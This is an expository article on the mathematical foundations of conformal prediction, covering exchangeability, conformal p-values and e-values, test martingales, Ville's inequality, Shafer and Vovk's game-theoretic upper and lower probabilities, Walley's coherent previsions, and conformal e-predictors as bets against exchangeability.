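# Game-theoretic probability and e-values as foundations of conformal prediction

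## Exchangeable data, conformal p-values and e-values

Conformal prediction is a technique in statistics and machine learning that turns the output of a prediction algorithm into a set of possible answers with a guaranteed error rate. Given a scan of a handwritten digit, an ordinary classifier returns one label, say 7. A conformal predictor built on the same classifier might return the set {1, 7}, with the guarantee that such sets miss the true digit with probability at most 5%, or another rate the user chooses. The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means roughly that the order of the data carries no information. It needs no further model of how the data arose, and it holds however bad the classifier is, though a bad classifier yields large and useless sets. Vladimir Vovk, a mathematician at Royal Holloway, University of London, developed the method with Alexander Gammerman and others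 in the late 1990s.

In the same period Vovk and the statistician Glenn Shafer were building game-theoretic probability, a foundation for probability theory that starts from betting. In it, a hypothesis loses credit when a bettor multiplies their starting capital at the odds it implies, and the upper probability of an event is the least starting capital that guarantees a bettor can finish with at least 1 if the event happens. The two projects overlap, since the precursor of conformal prediction scored each possible label with what statisticians now call an e-value, the payoff of a bet (Vovk 2024, *Conformal e-prediction*). P-values replaced e-values, probably because they lead to prediction sets whose error probability is easy to state, and because a 2002 theorem showed that the errors of these sets can be independent over time.

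### Exchangeable and IID data

The observations are denoted z₁, z₂, and so on. In prediction problems, each is a pair (x, y) of an object and its label. The observations are independent and identically distributed (IID), the usual assumption in machine learning, if each is drawn independently from the same unknown distribution Q. They are exchangeable if reordering them does not change their joint distribution. IID data are exchangeable, but so are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, where each card changes the odds on the next. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives a smaller example with two binary observations, where (0,1) and (1,0) have probability 3/8 each, and (0,0) and (1,1) have probability 1/8 each. Swapping the observations leaves their joint distribution unchanged, but they are dependent, since they differ with probability 3/4.

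De Finetti's theorem states that every infinite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of IID sequences, meaning that a distribution Q is chosen at random and all the observations are then drawn independently from Q. Bruno de Finetti proved this for binary data in 1929 and for real-valued data in 1937 (*De Finetti's theorem and related results for infinite weighted exchangeable sequences*, 2023), and Hewitt and Savage later extended it to nearly every kind of data that occurs in practice. *Testing exchangeability* (Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the mixture with two coins, one landing heads 30% of the time and the other 70%. If someone picks one of the coins at random and tosses it forever, the long-run proportion of heads will be either 30% or 70%, not 50%.

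The two-observation example above cannot arise in this way. A coin with bias q gives 0 and then 1 with probability q(1 − q), which is at most 1/4, so no mixture of coins can give this sequence probability 3/8. De Finetti's theorem therefore fails for sequences of a fixed finite length.

Vovk (2025) applies this to testing in *Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences*. If an event in the space of infinite sequences has probability at most ε under every IID distribution, it also has probability at most ε under every exchangeable distribution, because each exchangeable distribution is an average of IID ones. Such an event is therefore equally strong evidence against both hypotheses. At a fixed length N, however, evidence against IID need not be evidence against exchangeability. For example, a random shuffle of the numbers 1 to N is certain to contain each number exactly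 once, while IID sampling produces such a sequence with probability at most N!/Nᴺ, which is already below 1% at N = 7.

Conformal prediction relies only on exchangeability, which normally limits the smallest p-value it can reach from N observations to 1/N, far above N!/Nᴺ. Vovk thinks little is really lost, because for any set predictor that is valid only for IID data there is a conformal predictor that typically gives similar sets. The exceptions are data sequences that would themselves be strong evidence against the IID hypothesis.

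### Nonconformity scores and conformal p-values

A nonconformity score is a number that measures how strange one observation looks among the others. Almost any learning algorithm can supply one. For handwritten digits, Vovk (2020), in *Testing randomness*, divides the distance from an image to the nearest other image with the same label by the distance to the nearest image with a different label. An image labelled 7 therefore scores above 1 if its nearest neighbour is labelled 1. In regression, a common choice is the absolute residual, |y − f(x)|, where f is a fitted model. The only formal requirement is that shuffling the observations shuffles the scores in the same way and does not otherwise change them.

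Suppose n observations have scores α₁, …, αₙ and the last observation is the new one. Let G be the number of scores strictly greater than αₙ, and let T be the number equal to αₙ, with αₙ itself included. The smoothed conformal p-value is

p = (G + θT) / n,

where θ is a fresh random number, uniform between 0 and 1. Putting θ = 1 gives the unsmoothed version, which is the share of observations at least as strange as the new one.

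If a new score is higher than all 19 earlier scores, then G = 0, T = 1 and n = 20. The unsmoothed p-value is 1/20, or 0.05, and the smoothed p-value is θ/20, which lies between 0 and 0.05. If two of the earlier scores were higher than the new one, the unsmoothed p-value would be 3/20. With 19 earlier scores, the unsmoothed p-value cannot fall below 1/20 however large the new score is, because it depends only on the score's rank.

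The rank is uniform because exchangeable observations have exchangeable scores. Given the n scores but not their order, all n! orders are equally probable, so each score has probability 1/n of being last in the sequence. If no two scores are equal, the last score is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n. In the example, the new score exceeds the 19 others with probability 1/20.

If g of the n observations are tied at the same score, the last observation has that score with probability g/n, as *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets* (2026) proves in detail. Smoothing then spreads the p-value evenly over the interval from G/n to (G + g)/n. The interval's length equals this probability, so the smoothed p-value is exactly uniform on [0,1]. Without smoothing, ties can only increase the p-value. *Full Conformal Prediction under Stochastic Non-Conformity Measure*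 (2026) gives a short counting proof: at most k of the n observations can have a p-value of k/n or less, so by symmetry the last observation is one of them with probability at most k/n.

### Prediction sets and independent errors

To predict the label of a new object x, the conformal predictor tries every possible label y. It adds (x, y) to the data as if y were the true label, computes its p-value, and keeps y in the prediction set if the p-value exceeds ε. The true label is excluded only when its p-value is ε or less, which happens with probability at most ε. The coverage of the set, the probability that it contains the true label, is therefore at least 1 − ε, and exactly 1 − ε with smoothed p-values.

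Trying every label can mean refitting the model for every label, which is impractical for a large neural network. Split conformal prediction avoids this by fitting the model f on one part of the data and computing scores only on the part held back. With 19 held-back residuals and ε = 0.05, the prediction set is the interval f(x) plus or minus the largest residual; with ε = 0.1, it is f(x) plus or minus the second largest. If ε is smaller than 0.05, no p-value can be low enough to exclude a label, so the set contains every number. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this kind of coverage marginal. It is averaged over the random draw of both the earlier data and the new observation, so good coverage for some kinds of object can hide poor coverage for others.

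A guarantee for each single prediction does not determine how errors are distributed over a long run. Vovk describes an extreme case in which all predictions are wrong with probability ε and all are correct otherwise. Each prediction then has error probability ε, but the observed error rate is always 0 or 1. This cannot happen in the online protocol, where the predictor learns the true label after each step, adds the observation to the data and recomputes all scores at the next step. For IID data, the smoothed conformal p-values p₁, p₂, … are then independent and uniform on [0,1], and over a finite horizon exchangeability is enough. Errors at level ε are therefore independent, each occurring with probability ε. Over 1,000 steps at ε = 0.05, there will be about 50 errors, usually between 36 and 64.

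The proof works backwards in time, and *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (2025) gives one version. At a fixed step n, we condition on the first n observations as an unordered bag, all later observations in order, and the later values of θ. This determines every later p-value, because later scores depend on the first n observations only through the bag. It does not determine the order within the bag, and given the bag, pₙ is uniform, as before. So pₙ is independent of everything that follows it, and repeating the argument at each earlier step shows that all the p-values are independent.

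Recomputing the scores on a growing data set matters because p-values that all reuse one held-back sample are not in general independent (*FissionGuard*, 2026). If the 19 residuals in that sample happen to be unusually small, every later p-value will tend to be too small.

### E-values

An e-variable is a nonnegative random variable E whose expectation is at most 1 under the hypothesis being tested, and an e-value is the value it takes. If the hypothesis consists of many distributions, as exchangeability does, the condition must hold under each of them. E can be read as the payoff of a bet for which the bettor pays 1. If the hypothesis is true, the bettor does not profit on average, so a large payoff is evidence against the hypothesis. In *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, Ramdas and Wang (2024) trace the idea back through a century of likelihood ratios. Five researchers who had been using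 different words for it agreed on the current name during a video call in 2020.

Markov's inequality bounds the probability that an e-value E is large under the hypothesis. For any c > 0, the variable that equals 1 when E ≥ c and 0 otherwise never exceeds E/c. Taking expectations gives P(E ≥ c) ≤ 1/c. An e-value therefore reaches 20 with probability at most 1/20, which is also the bound on the probability of a p-value of 0.05 or less.

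Only an all-or-nothing bet, which pays 20 with probability 1/20 and otherwise nothing, attains the bound at 20. Most e-variables reach 20 less often. In a standard two-sided test of a normal mean, Ramdas and Wang find that the p-value falls to 0.01 when the test statistic is about 2.58, while the e-variable they compare it with reaches 100 only at 3.27. But e-values are easy to combine. The average of several e-values is an e-value however they depend on each other, and the product of independent e-values is also an e-value.

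The reciprocal of a p-value is not generally an e-value, because the expectation of 1/p is infinite when p is uniform. Ramdas and Wang explain this in betting terms. For any r chosen in advance, a ticket that costs 1 and pays 1/r if p ≤ r is a fair bet. But 1/p is the payoff of the best such ticket, chosen after p is known.

Vovk and Wang (2019) show in *E-values* that a decreasing function f on [0,1] turns every p-value into an e-value exactly when its integral is at most 1. One family of such functions is f(p) = κp^(κ−1), with κ between 0 and 1. At κ = 1/2, a p-value of 0.05 becomes an e-value of about 2.2, 0.01 becomes 5, and 0.0001 becomes 50. Another permitted function equals 20 if p ≤ 0.05 and 0 otherwise. It preserves the decision at the 5% level but discards all other information, including the difference between p-values of 0.049 and 0.00001.

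An e-value e can be converted to a p-value in essentially one way, by taking the smaller of 1 and 1/e. Vovk and Wang prove that this is at least as good as every alternative. The conversion doesn't change the test's decision at any threshold α, since 1/e ≤ α exactly when e ≥ 1/α. But the resulting p-value is conservative, because under the null hypothesis the reciprocal of an e-variable is never uniform, and for most thresholds α it falls below α with probability less than α. Ramdas and Wang illustrate the losses in both directions by converting p = 0.01 to an e-value of 9 with the function p^(−1/2) − 1, then converting back to a p-value of 1/9.

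### Bets that accumulate

When data arrive one at a time, the bettor can bet repeatedly. A filtration is the record of what the bettor knows at each step, and it only grows. A stopping time is a rule for when to stop that uses only the record so far, such as "stop when the capital first reaches 20". The rule "stop just before the capital starts to fall" is not a stopping time, because it depends on what happens next. A test martingale is the capital of a bettor who starts with 1, never goes into debt and always bets at fair odds under the hypothesis. In symbols, M₀ = 1, Mₜ ≥ 0, and the expected value of Mₜ given the record up to step t − 1 equals Mₜ₋₁. If the expected value may also be lower than Mₜ₋₁, because some bets are unfavourable, M is a test supermartingale.

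For example, suppose the hypothesis is that a coin is fair, but the bettor suspects that it lands heads three times in four. The bettor places bets that multiply the capital by 1.5 after heads and by 0.5 after tails. Under the hypothesis the average factor is 1, so the game is fair. After seven heads and one tail, the capital has grown by a factor of 1.5⁷ × 0.5, or about 8.5.

An e-process is more general than a test martingale. Ramdas and colleagues define it as a nonnegative process, computed from the data observed so far, whose expectation under the hypothesis is at most 1 at every stopping time. Every test martingale has this property, because a bettor who chooses when to leave a fair game gains nothing on average. A sequence of e-values may lack it. Suppose that at each step an independent bet pays 20 with probability 1/20 and nothing otherwise. Each payoff is an e-value, but someone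 who waits for the first success and reports that payoff will report 20 every time. The extra generality of e-processes is useful when the hypothesis contains many distributions. One can run a separate test martingale against each distribution and report the smallest capital at each step; the result is an e-process but not necessarily a martingale.

Ville's inequality, named after Jean Ville, who brought martingales into probability theory in 1939, extends Markov's inequality from a single time to all times at once. Under the hypothesis, the probability that a test martingale or e-process M ever reaches c is at most 1/c. To prove this, suppose the bettor stops when M first reaches c, or at step n if that happens sooner. This is a stopping time, so the expected capital at the stop is at most 1. If M has reached c by step n, the capital at the stop is at least c, so c times the probability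 of reaching c by step n is at most 1. This bound does not depend on n, so it also holds as n grows without limit.

A p-value computed once, at a sample size fixed in advance, has no such protection. Under the hypothesis, the chance that it is 0.05 or less is at most 5% at each given sample size. But a scientist who recomputes the p-value after every few subjects, and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05, has a much larger chance of a false finding. For common tests such as the t-test, that chance rises to 100% if the scientist continues long enough. The p-value also depends on plans that the data do not show. Ramdas and Wang take eight tosses with results 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1. The p-value is 0.035 if the plan was to toss eight times, but 0.078 if the plan was to toss until five heads came in a row. The bettor's capital is 8.5 under either plan, and it is valid under either plan.

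Ville's inequality is not tight, and *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) derives an exact identity that accounts for the slack at any finite horizon. Some of the slack comes from overshoot, as when capital jumps past a threshold of 20, from 18 to 27. Even with this slack, a test that can stop early can need fewer observations on average than one with a fixed sample size. Ramdas and Wang compare two tests of a fair coin against one that lands heads 60% of the time, both with error rates of about 5% in either direction. The best test with a fixed sample size needs 280 tosses. A sequential test that rejects fairness when the capital reaches 20, and stops without rejecting when it falls to 0.05, needs about 138 tosses on average if the coin is fair and 139 if it is biased. When the true bias is only 55%, which neither test was designed for, both detect it about half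 the time, and the average length of the sequential test rises to about 235 tosses.

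## Upper and lower probabilities defined by a betting game

For a test martingale, a probability distribution determines which bets are fair. Shafer and Vovk instead start with a game that offers certain bets, and they derive probabilities from what a bettor can achieve with those bets.

### The players and the rules

Shafer (2010), in *A Betting Interpretation for Probabilities and Dempster-Shafer Degrees of Belief*, describes a simple version with three players: Forecaster, Sceptic and Reality. Each round has four steps:

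1. Forecaster announces a price p, between 0 and 1, for a ticket that pays 1 if some event happens and nothing otherwise.
2. Sceptic chooses a number s of tickets to buy. A negative s means selling.
3. Reality decides whether the event happens (y = 1) or not (y = 0).
4. Sceptic's capital changes from K to K + s(y − p).

All three players see every move. If Sceptic has a capital of 1 and buys two tickets at a price of 0.25 each, the capital becomes 2.5 if the event happens and 0.5 if it does not. The bettor who multiplies the capital by 1.5 after heads and by 0.5 after tails is playing this game at a price of 0.5, and spends half the capital on heads tickets each time.

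Sceptic must never risk going into debt. With capital K, Sceptic can buy at most K/p tickets at price p or sell at most K/(1 − p). At a price of 0.25 and a capital of 1, the limits are 4 bought and 4/3 sold. Debt is ruled out because a profit is evidence against Forecaster only relative to the money risked to make it. A bettor with unlimited credit could double the stake after every loss and come out ahead at the first win, even against excellent forecasts. The rule applies in every round because a player in debt may never recover, since Reality can always choose the outcome on which Sceptic's bet does not pay.

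Forecaster can set each price after seeing everything that has happened so far, and needs no joint probability distribution for the whole sequence. A financial market fits the same scheme, with a share's opening price as p, its closing price as y, and a speculator as Sceptic. The efficient market hypothesis then becomes the claim that the speculator will not multiply the capital risked by a large factor. Shafer points out that one can test this claim without assuming that share prices follow any probability distribution.

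In more general games, Reality has more than two moves and Sceptic has more bets to choose from. *Imprecise Probability Trees* (de Cooman and Hermans, 2008) surveys the rules that Shafer and Vovk impose on these games. Reality's options may depend on Reality's own earlier moves but not on Sceptic's. The gain from a bet depends only on the current situation and Reality's next move. Sceptic may add bets together and scale them up or down. The game must also be coherent, which means that for every available bet, Reality has a move that gives Sceptic no gain. *Lévy's zero-one law in game-theoretic probability* (Shafer, Vovk and Takemura, 2009) describes a game without coherence as a "money machine" for Sceptic.

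### Probabilities as hedging prices

Let f be a payoff that depends on Reality's moves. Its upper price is the least starting capital from which Sceptic has a strategy that ends with at least f, whatever Reality does:

upper price of f = inf {α : α + (total gain of some strategy) ≥ f on every path}.

The lower price of f is minus the upper price of −f. It is the most that Sceptic can borrow at the start and be certain of repaying out of f. The upper and lower probabilities of an event are the upper and lower prices of a payoff that is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. The lower probability equals 1 minus the upper probability of the complement, and in a coherent game it never exceeds the event's upper probability.

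Suppose that a ticket on heads and a ticket on tails each cost 0.6, and that Sceptic may buy tickets but not sell them. A starting capital of 0.6 buys one heads ticket, so the upper probability of heads is at most 0.6. To see that it is not lower, suppose that Reality tosses a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6. Heads tickets are then fair and tails tickets lose money on average, so Sceptic's expected final capital is at most the starting capital. A strategy that always delivers at least 1 on heads and never ends in debt has an expected final capital of at least 0.6, so it must start with at least 0.6. The upper probability of heads is therefore 0.6. By symmetry, the upper probability of tails is also 0.6, so the lower probability of heads is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

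The game is coherent because one ticket of each kind costs 1.2 in total and pays exactly 1. If each ticket cost 0.4, Sceptic could buy one of each for 0.8 and collect 1, a sure profit of 0.2 that he could multiply by buying more pairs. Coherence therefore requires the two prices to total at least 1. If they total exactly 1, the upper and lower probabilities of heads coincide, and heads has an ordinary probability.

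For several tosses, the calculation starts at the last toss and works backwards. To finish a toss with a if the coin lands on one side and a smaller amount b if it lands on the other, Sceptic keeps b in cash and buys a − b tickets on the side that yields a. This costs b + 0.6(a − b), or 0.6a + 0.4b, which is the upper price. The lower price is 0.4a + 0.6b. The table applies these formulas to two tosses, starting with the second.

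| Payoff of 1 for | Price | After heads | After tails | At the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two heads | upper | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| two heads | lower | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 |
| at least one tail | upper | 0.6 | 1 | 0.84 |
| one head and one tail | upper | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

In the first row's strategy, Sceptic starts with 0.36 and buys 0.6 of a heads ticket. If the coin lands heads, Sceptic has 0.6, which buys a whole heads ticket for the second toss. The lower probability of two heads is 0.16, which agrees with 1 − 0.84. More generally, if the probability of heads lies within δ of one half at each toss, de Cooman and Hermans give n heads in a row a lower probability of (1/2 − δ)ⁿ. They also show that in a Markov chain, where the next state depends only on the current one, the time needed for such a backward calculation grows only linearly with the number of steps, while trying every combination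 of extreme probabilities takes exponentially longer.

These calculations used only ticket prices, not a probability measure. The resulting upper probabilities do not form a probability measure either, since those of heads and tails add up to 1.2. They satisfy a weaker law, that the upper probability of "A or B" is at most the sum of the upper probabilities of A and B, because combining a strategy that hedges A with one that hedges B hedges "A or B". Games of this kind can leave many bets without a price. Exchangeability, for example, sets odds on the order of the observations but not on their values.

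### Ville's result in the game

Ville's inequality follows almost directly from the game's definition of upper probability. If a strategy starts with capital 1 and never risks debt, Sceptic can hedge the event that its capital ever reaches c by starting with 1/c, placing the same bets at 1/c of the size, and stopping when the scaled capital reaches 1. The upper probability of that event is therefore at most 1/c. Conversely, if an event has upper probability below 1/c, some strategy multiplies its starting capital by more than c whenever the event happens.

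Ville also proved a version for events of probability zero. As Ramdas and colleagues describe it, for any such event there is a betting strategy whose capital grows to infinity if the event happens. For example, in an endless series of fair tosses, the share of heads has probability zero of staying above 54%. A bettor who multiplies the capital by 1.1 after each head and by 0.9 after each tail turns 1 into about 150 when 550 of 1,000 tosses land heads. The capital grows exponentially for as long as the share of heads stays above 54%.

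Sceptic can profit from every lasting deviation from one half by dividing the starting capital among smaller and smaller stakes on heads and on tails. Either the share of heads therefore tends to one half or Sceptic's capital grows without limit, which is a law of large numbers proved without a probability measure. Shafer states a similar result for a Forecaster who changes the price in every round, where either the share of rounds in which the event happens comes close to the average price or Sceptic's capital becomes very large.

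### Cournot's principle

Shafer and Vovk connect these prices with what actually happens through Cournot's principle, which states that an event of very small probability, singled out in advance, will not happen. In the game, the principle applies to events of very small upper probability. It is named after Antoine Augustin Cournot (1801–1877), who, according to Shafer, was the first to argue that the only link between probability theory and the observable world is the prediction that events of very small probability will not occur. In the later nineteenth century the principle gained a real role in physics, above all in Ludwig Boltzmann's statistical account of the second law of thermodynamics, as Shafer and Vovk recount in *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*. Émile Borel, Paul Lévy and Andrei Kolmogorov all regarded it as fundamental to the meaning of probability, but it was never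 widely adopted in the English-language literature.

One objection is that improbable events happen all the time. Any particular sequence of 20 fair tosses has a probability of about one in a million, and one of these sequences must occur. *Impugning Randomness, Convincingly* (2016) concedes that the bare principle fails for this reason and adds two conditions: someone must specify the event before the trial, and the prediction must concern a single run. It warns against specifying too many events, since one of them may then be likely to happen. Shafer also accepts an event that is very simple or that a plausible rival hypothesis makes probable. There can even be a fair number of such events if the threshold is low enough, because the probability that any of them happens is still small.

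The betting version of the principle is that a strategy will not multiply the capital it risks by a large factor. This makes the first condition harder to overlook, because Sceptic must choose a strategy before playing it. A bettor who names the results of the 20 tosses in advance and stakes everything on each one turns 1 into about a million if they all come up as named, while someone who picks out the sequence afterwards wins nothing. The two versions are equivalent when a full probability distribution is available and the event in one matches the strategy in the other. The betting version still applies when only some bets have prices.

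Cournot's principle gives meaning to a probability of 40% only through long sequences, and the same is true of the interval from 0.4 to 0.6 in the coin game. De Cooman and Hermans prove a weak law of large numbers for coherent games. It implies that the upper probability of the share of heads in N tosses exceeding 0.6 + ε is at most exp(−Nε²/4). For 2,000 tosses and ε = 0.1, the upper probability of more than 70% heads is therefore at most about 0.7%, and by symmetry the same bound holds for less than 30% heads. Someone who accepts the ticket prices and applies Cournot's principle to events this unlikely expects between 30% and 70% heads, and with more tosses this range narrows towards 40% to 60%. The prices do not imply that the share of heads settles at any particular value within that range.

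How small a probability one can neglect depends on the context, and Borel set different thresholds for human, terrestrial and cosmic matters. In modern probability theory, a probability measure is a mathematical object separate from any experiment, so *Cournot's principle for measure-theoretic probability* (2024) also uses Cournot's principle to decide whether a measure belongs to a given experiment. Likewise, in the betting game, if Sceptic becomes rich, we conclude that the prices were wrong for this Reality.

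### Walley's betting rates

Peter Walley reached very similar mathematics from a different starting point, a theory of rational belief, in his 1991 book. A gamble is a payoff that depends on an unknown outcome. A person's lower prevision for a gamble is the highest price at which they are willing to buy it, and their upper prevision is the lowest price at which they are willing to sell it. For a ticket that pays 1 if an event happens, these prices are the person's lower and upper probabilities. Walley allows a gap between the two prices, in which the person neither buys nor sells, whereas de Finetti had required a single fair price for both. Someone who knows nothing about the event might buy the ticket only for 0 and sell it only for 1.

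Under Walley's notion of coherence, a person accepts every gamble that cannot lose, rejects every gamble that can lose but cannot win, and accepts sums and positive multiples of gambles they already accept. With these rules, a few stated prices can imply many others. In one of de Cooman and Hermans's examples, a ball in an urn may be red, green or blue, and a person will pay up to 1/4 for a ticket on each colour. Tickets on red and green are together worth at least 1/2 to this person, so the upper probability of blue is 1/2.

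The coin game fits this description if Forecaster is such a person. When Forecaster sells a tails ticket for 0.6, Forecaster gains 0.6 on heads and loses 0.4 on tails, the same as when buying a heads ticket for 0.4. Forecaster therefore sells heads at 0.6 and buys it at 0.4, which are the upper and lower probabilities that Sceptic finds by hedging.

De Cooman and Hermans proved that this match holds generally for bounded protocols, which are games that end after a limited number of moves. Forecaster states at the outset which gambles on Reality's next move Forecaster would accept in each situation the game might reach. Walley's rules then determine the smallest set of gambles on the whole game that Forecaster must also accept, and this set implies buying and selling prices. Their theorem is that these prices equal the lower and upper prices in the game where Sceptic takes the other side of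 Forecaster's gambles. Conversely, every coherent protocol that meets the rules above matches some set of acceptable gambles.

Because the proof allows Reality infinitely many options at each move, it needs one more rule. If a stopping rule divides the possible courses of the game into separate situations, and Forecaster accepts a gamble contingent on each of them, then Forecaster must accept the gamble as a whole. When Reality has only finitely many options at each move, this rule follows from the others.

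The match also depends on Forecaster's commitments concerning only the next move. In Walley's theory generally, calculating in two stages can lose information. In the urn example, the lower probability of green is 1/4. If the person will first learn whether the ball is blue, the lower probability of green becomes 0 if it is blue and 1/3 if it is not, and the lower prevision of this new quantity is only 1/6. In a tree built from commitments about the next move, the one-stage and two-stage calculations always agree, which is why backward recursion works.

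Walley and Shafer and Vovk agree on the numbers but interpret them differently. Walley treats the price of 0.6 as a commitment by a person willing to trade. For Shafer and Vovk, the price may come from a scientific theory, a market or an algorithm. Shafer contrasts offering to bet at certain odds with judging that no strategy for exploiting those odds will multiply the capital it risks by a large factor.

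Prices can be coherent in Walley's sense and still fail Shafer and Vovk's test. Suppose that Forecaster keeps selling heads tickets at 0.6 while 18 of 20 tosses land heads. These prices are coherent because no combination of tickets guarantees Forecaster a loss. But if Sceptic spends three quarters of the current capital on heads tickets before each toss, the capital is multiplied by 1.5 after heads and by 0.25 after tails, so it grows from 1 to about 92 over the 20 tosses. By Cournot's principle, this growth discredits the prices.

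The theorem concerns prices that Forecaster agrees to at the start, contingent on reaching a later situation. Forecaster might name different prices once that situation is reached, and de Cooman and Hermans stress that it is far from obvious how the two sets of prices should be related.

### Games without a last round

Many events of interest have no deadline, such as Sceptic's capital ever reaching 20 or any statement about long-run frequencies. In an endless game, Sceptic hedges a payoff f if Sceptic never borrows more than some fixed amount and the lower limit of the capital is at least f on every path. De Cooman and Hermans noted that the match with Walley's theory is less immediate for this definition, because it implicitly uses stronger axioms than his.

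Suppose a coin is certain to land heads, so heads tickets cost 1 and tails tickets are free. For every n, the upper probability of a tail within n tosses is 0. Walley's rules alone still allow the upper probability of a tail ever appearing to be 1, because each acceptable combination of gambles extends only a limited number of tosses ahead. In the game, this upper probability is 0 because Sceptic can take a free tails ticket at every toss.

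The missing ingredient is continuity, as T'Joens, De Bock and de Cooman (2020), in *A Particular Upper Expectation as Global Belief Model*, showed for games in which Reality has finitely many options in each round. They place five conditions on an upper expectation, which assigns a price to every payoff in every situation:

1. For a payoff that depends only on the next round, the price agrees with the local price for that round.
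2. The price in a situation depends only on the paths that go through that situation.
3. The price now is at most the price now of next round's price.
4. A payoff that is at least as large on every path has a price at least as high.
5. Suppose the payoffs f₁, f₂, … share a lower bound and converge to f on every path, and finitely many rounds settle each of them. The price of f is then at most the upper limit of their prices.

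Conditions 2 and 3 apply only to bounded payoffs that are settled in finitely many rounds, since two people could actually exchange only these. Several upper expectations may satisfy all five conditions, and T'Joens and colleagues prove that the largest is Shafer and Vovk's game-theoretic one. It is also the most cautious, because it corresponds to the highest selling prices. One can therefore adopt it based on these conditions, without thinking about bets.

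If payoffs with a common lower bound increase towards f, their upper prices converge to that of f, but this can fail for decreasing payoffs. *Continuity of the Shafer-Vovk-Ville Operator* (T'Joens, de Cooman and De Bock, 2018) gives a counterexample in which tickets on heads and on tails both cost 1, so betting is useless. Let Aₙ be the event that the first n tosses land heads but some later toss does not. Every Aₙ has upper probability 1, since Reality can always bring it about. But no path belongs to all of these events, so they shrink to the impossible event, which has upper probability 0. In *Game-Theoretic Upper Expectations for Discrete-Time Finite-State Uncertain Processes*, T'Joens, De Bock and de Cooman (2020) prove that upper prices do converge for decreasing payoffs if each payoff depends on only finitely many rounds. The events Aₙ do not meet this condition, because a tail can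 come arbitrarily late.

These results make some infinite problems computable. The number of tosses needed to get the first head has no upper limit, but one can stop counting at n tosses, calculate the upper price by working backwards from the last toss, and let n grow. With tickets at 0.6, the upper price is 1.6 for n = 2 and about 2.48 for n = 10, and it tends to 2.5. The lower price tends to about 1.67.

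### Upper probability as a supremum over measures

The price interval for heads can also be interpreted as a range containing the coin's true probability of heads, which is then between 0.4 and 0.6 at each toss. Choosing a probability in this range for every possible history of earlier tosses defines an ordinary probability measure on sequences. Such measures are called compatible with the ticket prices. One can then ask for the largest probability that any compatible measure gives to an event.

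With a fixed number of tosses, this supremum equals the game's upper probability. It cannot be larger, because all the tickets are fair or unfavourable under every compatible measure. Sceptic's capital therefore does not grow on average, so the starting capital needed to hedge the event is at least the event's probability. The supremum also cannot be smaller. The backward calculation gives the better outcome a weight of 0.6 at each step, which is a permitted probability, and these weights together form a compatible measure under which the event's probability equals the upper probability.

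If every local price is an exact probability, there is only one compatible measure. T'Joens and colleagues, building on Ville's idea, show that the game's upper expectation then equals the ordinary expectation for every measurable payoff that has a lower bound, even in endless games. (Measurable payoffs are those to which ordinary probability theory can assign expectations.) For intervals of prices, T'Joens and De Bock (2021), in *Global Upper Expectations for Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes*, prove that the game's upper expectation equals the supremum over compatible measures for all measurable payoffs with a lower bound, and for limits of increasing or decreasing sequences of bounded payoffs that are each settled after finitely many rounds. They knew of no payoff for which the two values differ, but had no proof that they always agree.

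Their theorem assumes that Reality has finitely many options in each round and that the local prices for every situation are fixed in advance. Shafer and Vovk had proved a similar result for a Forecaster who may also react to Sceptic's earlier bets. To allow this, they had to add topological conditions on the local prices, and their result covers only bounded payoffs.

Some compatible measures let the coin's bias change from toss to toss. With a constant bias, the probability of one head and one tail in two tosses is at most 0.5, but the upper probability in the table is 0.6. A compatible measure attains 0.6 by giving heads probability 0.4 after a head and 0.6 after a tail. Tickets sold toss by toss cannot enforce a constant bias. The supremum over IID coins with a bias between 0.4 and 0.6 is therefore a different upper probability, and it is smaller for this event.

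## Conformal e-predictors as bets against exchangeability

Shafer and Vovk's *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (2008) uses the odds that exchangeability implies for the order of the observations to define a betting game that runs backwards in time. Conformal e-values are the payoffs of bets in this game.

### Betting on which observation came last

Suppose that a bag holds N observations, with no record of the order in which they arrived. The game has four steps:

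1. Reality announces the contents of the bag.
2. Sceptic buys tickets on which observation arrived last. When the bag holds n observations, a ticket on any one of them costs 1/n and pays 1 if that observation was the last.
3. Reality reveals the last observation and removes it from the bag.
4. Sceptic and Reality repeat steps 2 and 3 with the smaller bag until it is empty.

These prices are fair if the data are exchangeable, because each observation in the bag then has probability 1/n of having come last, whatever Reality has already revealed about later ones. Tickets on all n observations cost 1 in total and pay exactly 1, so once the bag is known, every event about the order has an exact probability. The contents of the bag have no price, so an event that depends only on them, such as the average observation exceeding 10, has upper probability 1 and lower probability 0.

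The unsmoothed conformal p-value is the price of a set of tickets in this game. If k of the n observations are at least as strange as the last one, the p-value is k/n, which is what one ticket on each of those k observations costs in total. But Sceptic has to decide how to spread the money over the whole bag before Reality reveals the last observation, and nobody knows until then which k tickets to buy.

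### Nonconformity e-measures

Let αᵢ be the number of tickets that Sceptic buys on observation i. Together the tickets cost (α₁ + … + αₙ)/n, so a capital of 1 is enough exactly when the average of the αᵢ is at most 1. If observation n turns out to be the last, the tickets pay αₙ.

Vovk defines a nonconformity e-measure as a nonconformity score whose values are nonnegative and average at most 1 over any finite sequence of observations. The bound on the average ensures that Sceptic can afford the bet with a starting capital of 1. As usual for nonconformity scores, reordering the observations only reorders the scores, so Sceptic's bet depends only on the contents of the bag. A nonconformity e-measure is therefore a strategy for one round of the backward game.

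Any nonnegative nonconformity score yields such a strategy if Sceptic divides the whole capital in proportion to the scores. The payoff is then

e = nαₙ / (α₁ + … + αₙ).

If all the scores are 0, Sceptic buys one ticket on each observation and gets the money back. The payoff never exceeds n, and it reaches n only if every other score is 0.

If the 19 held-back residuals from the earlier example of split conformal prediction add up to 38, a new residual of 12 gives an e-value of 20 × 12/50 = 4.8, and a new residual of 1,000 gives about 19.3. The unsmoothed p-value is 0.05 in both cases, provided that 12 is larger than all the earlier residuals. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) calls this normalised score the "soft-rank e-variable" and treats it as a standard e-value for conformal prediction.

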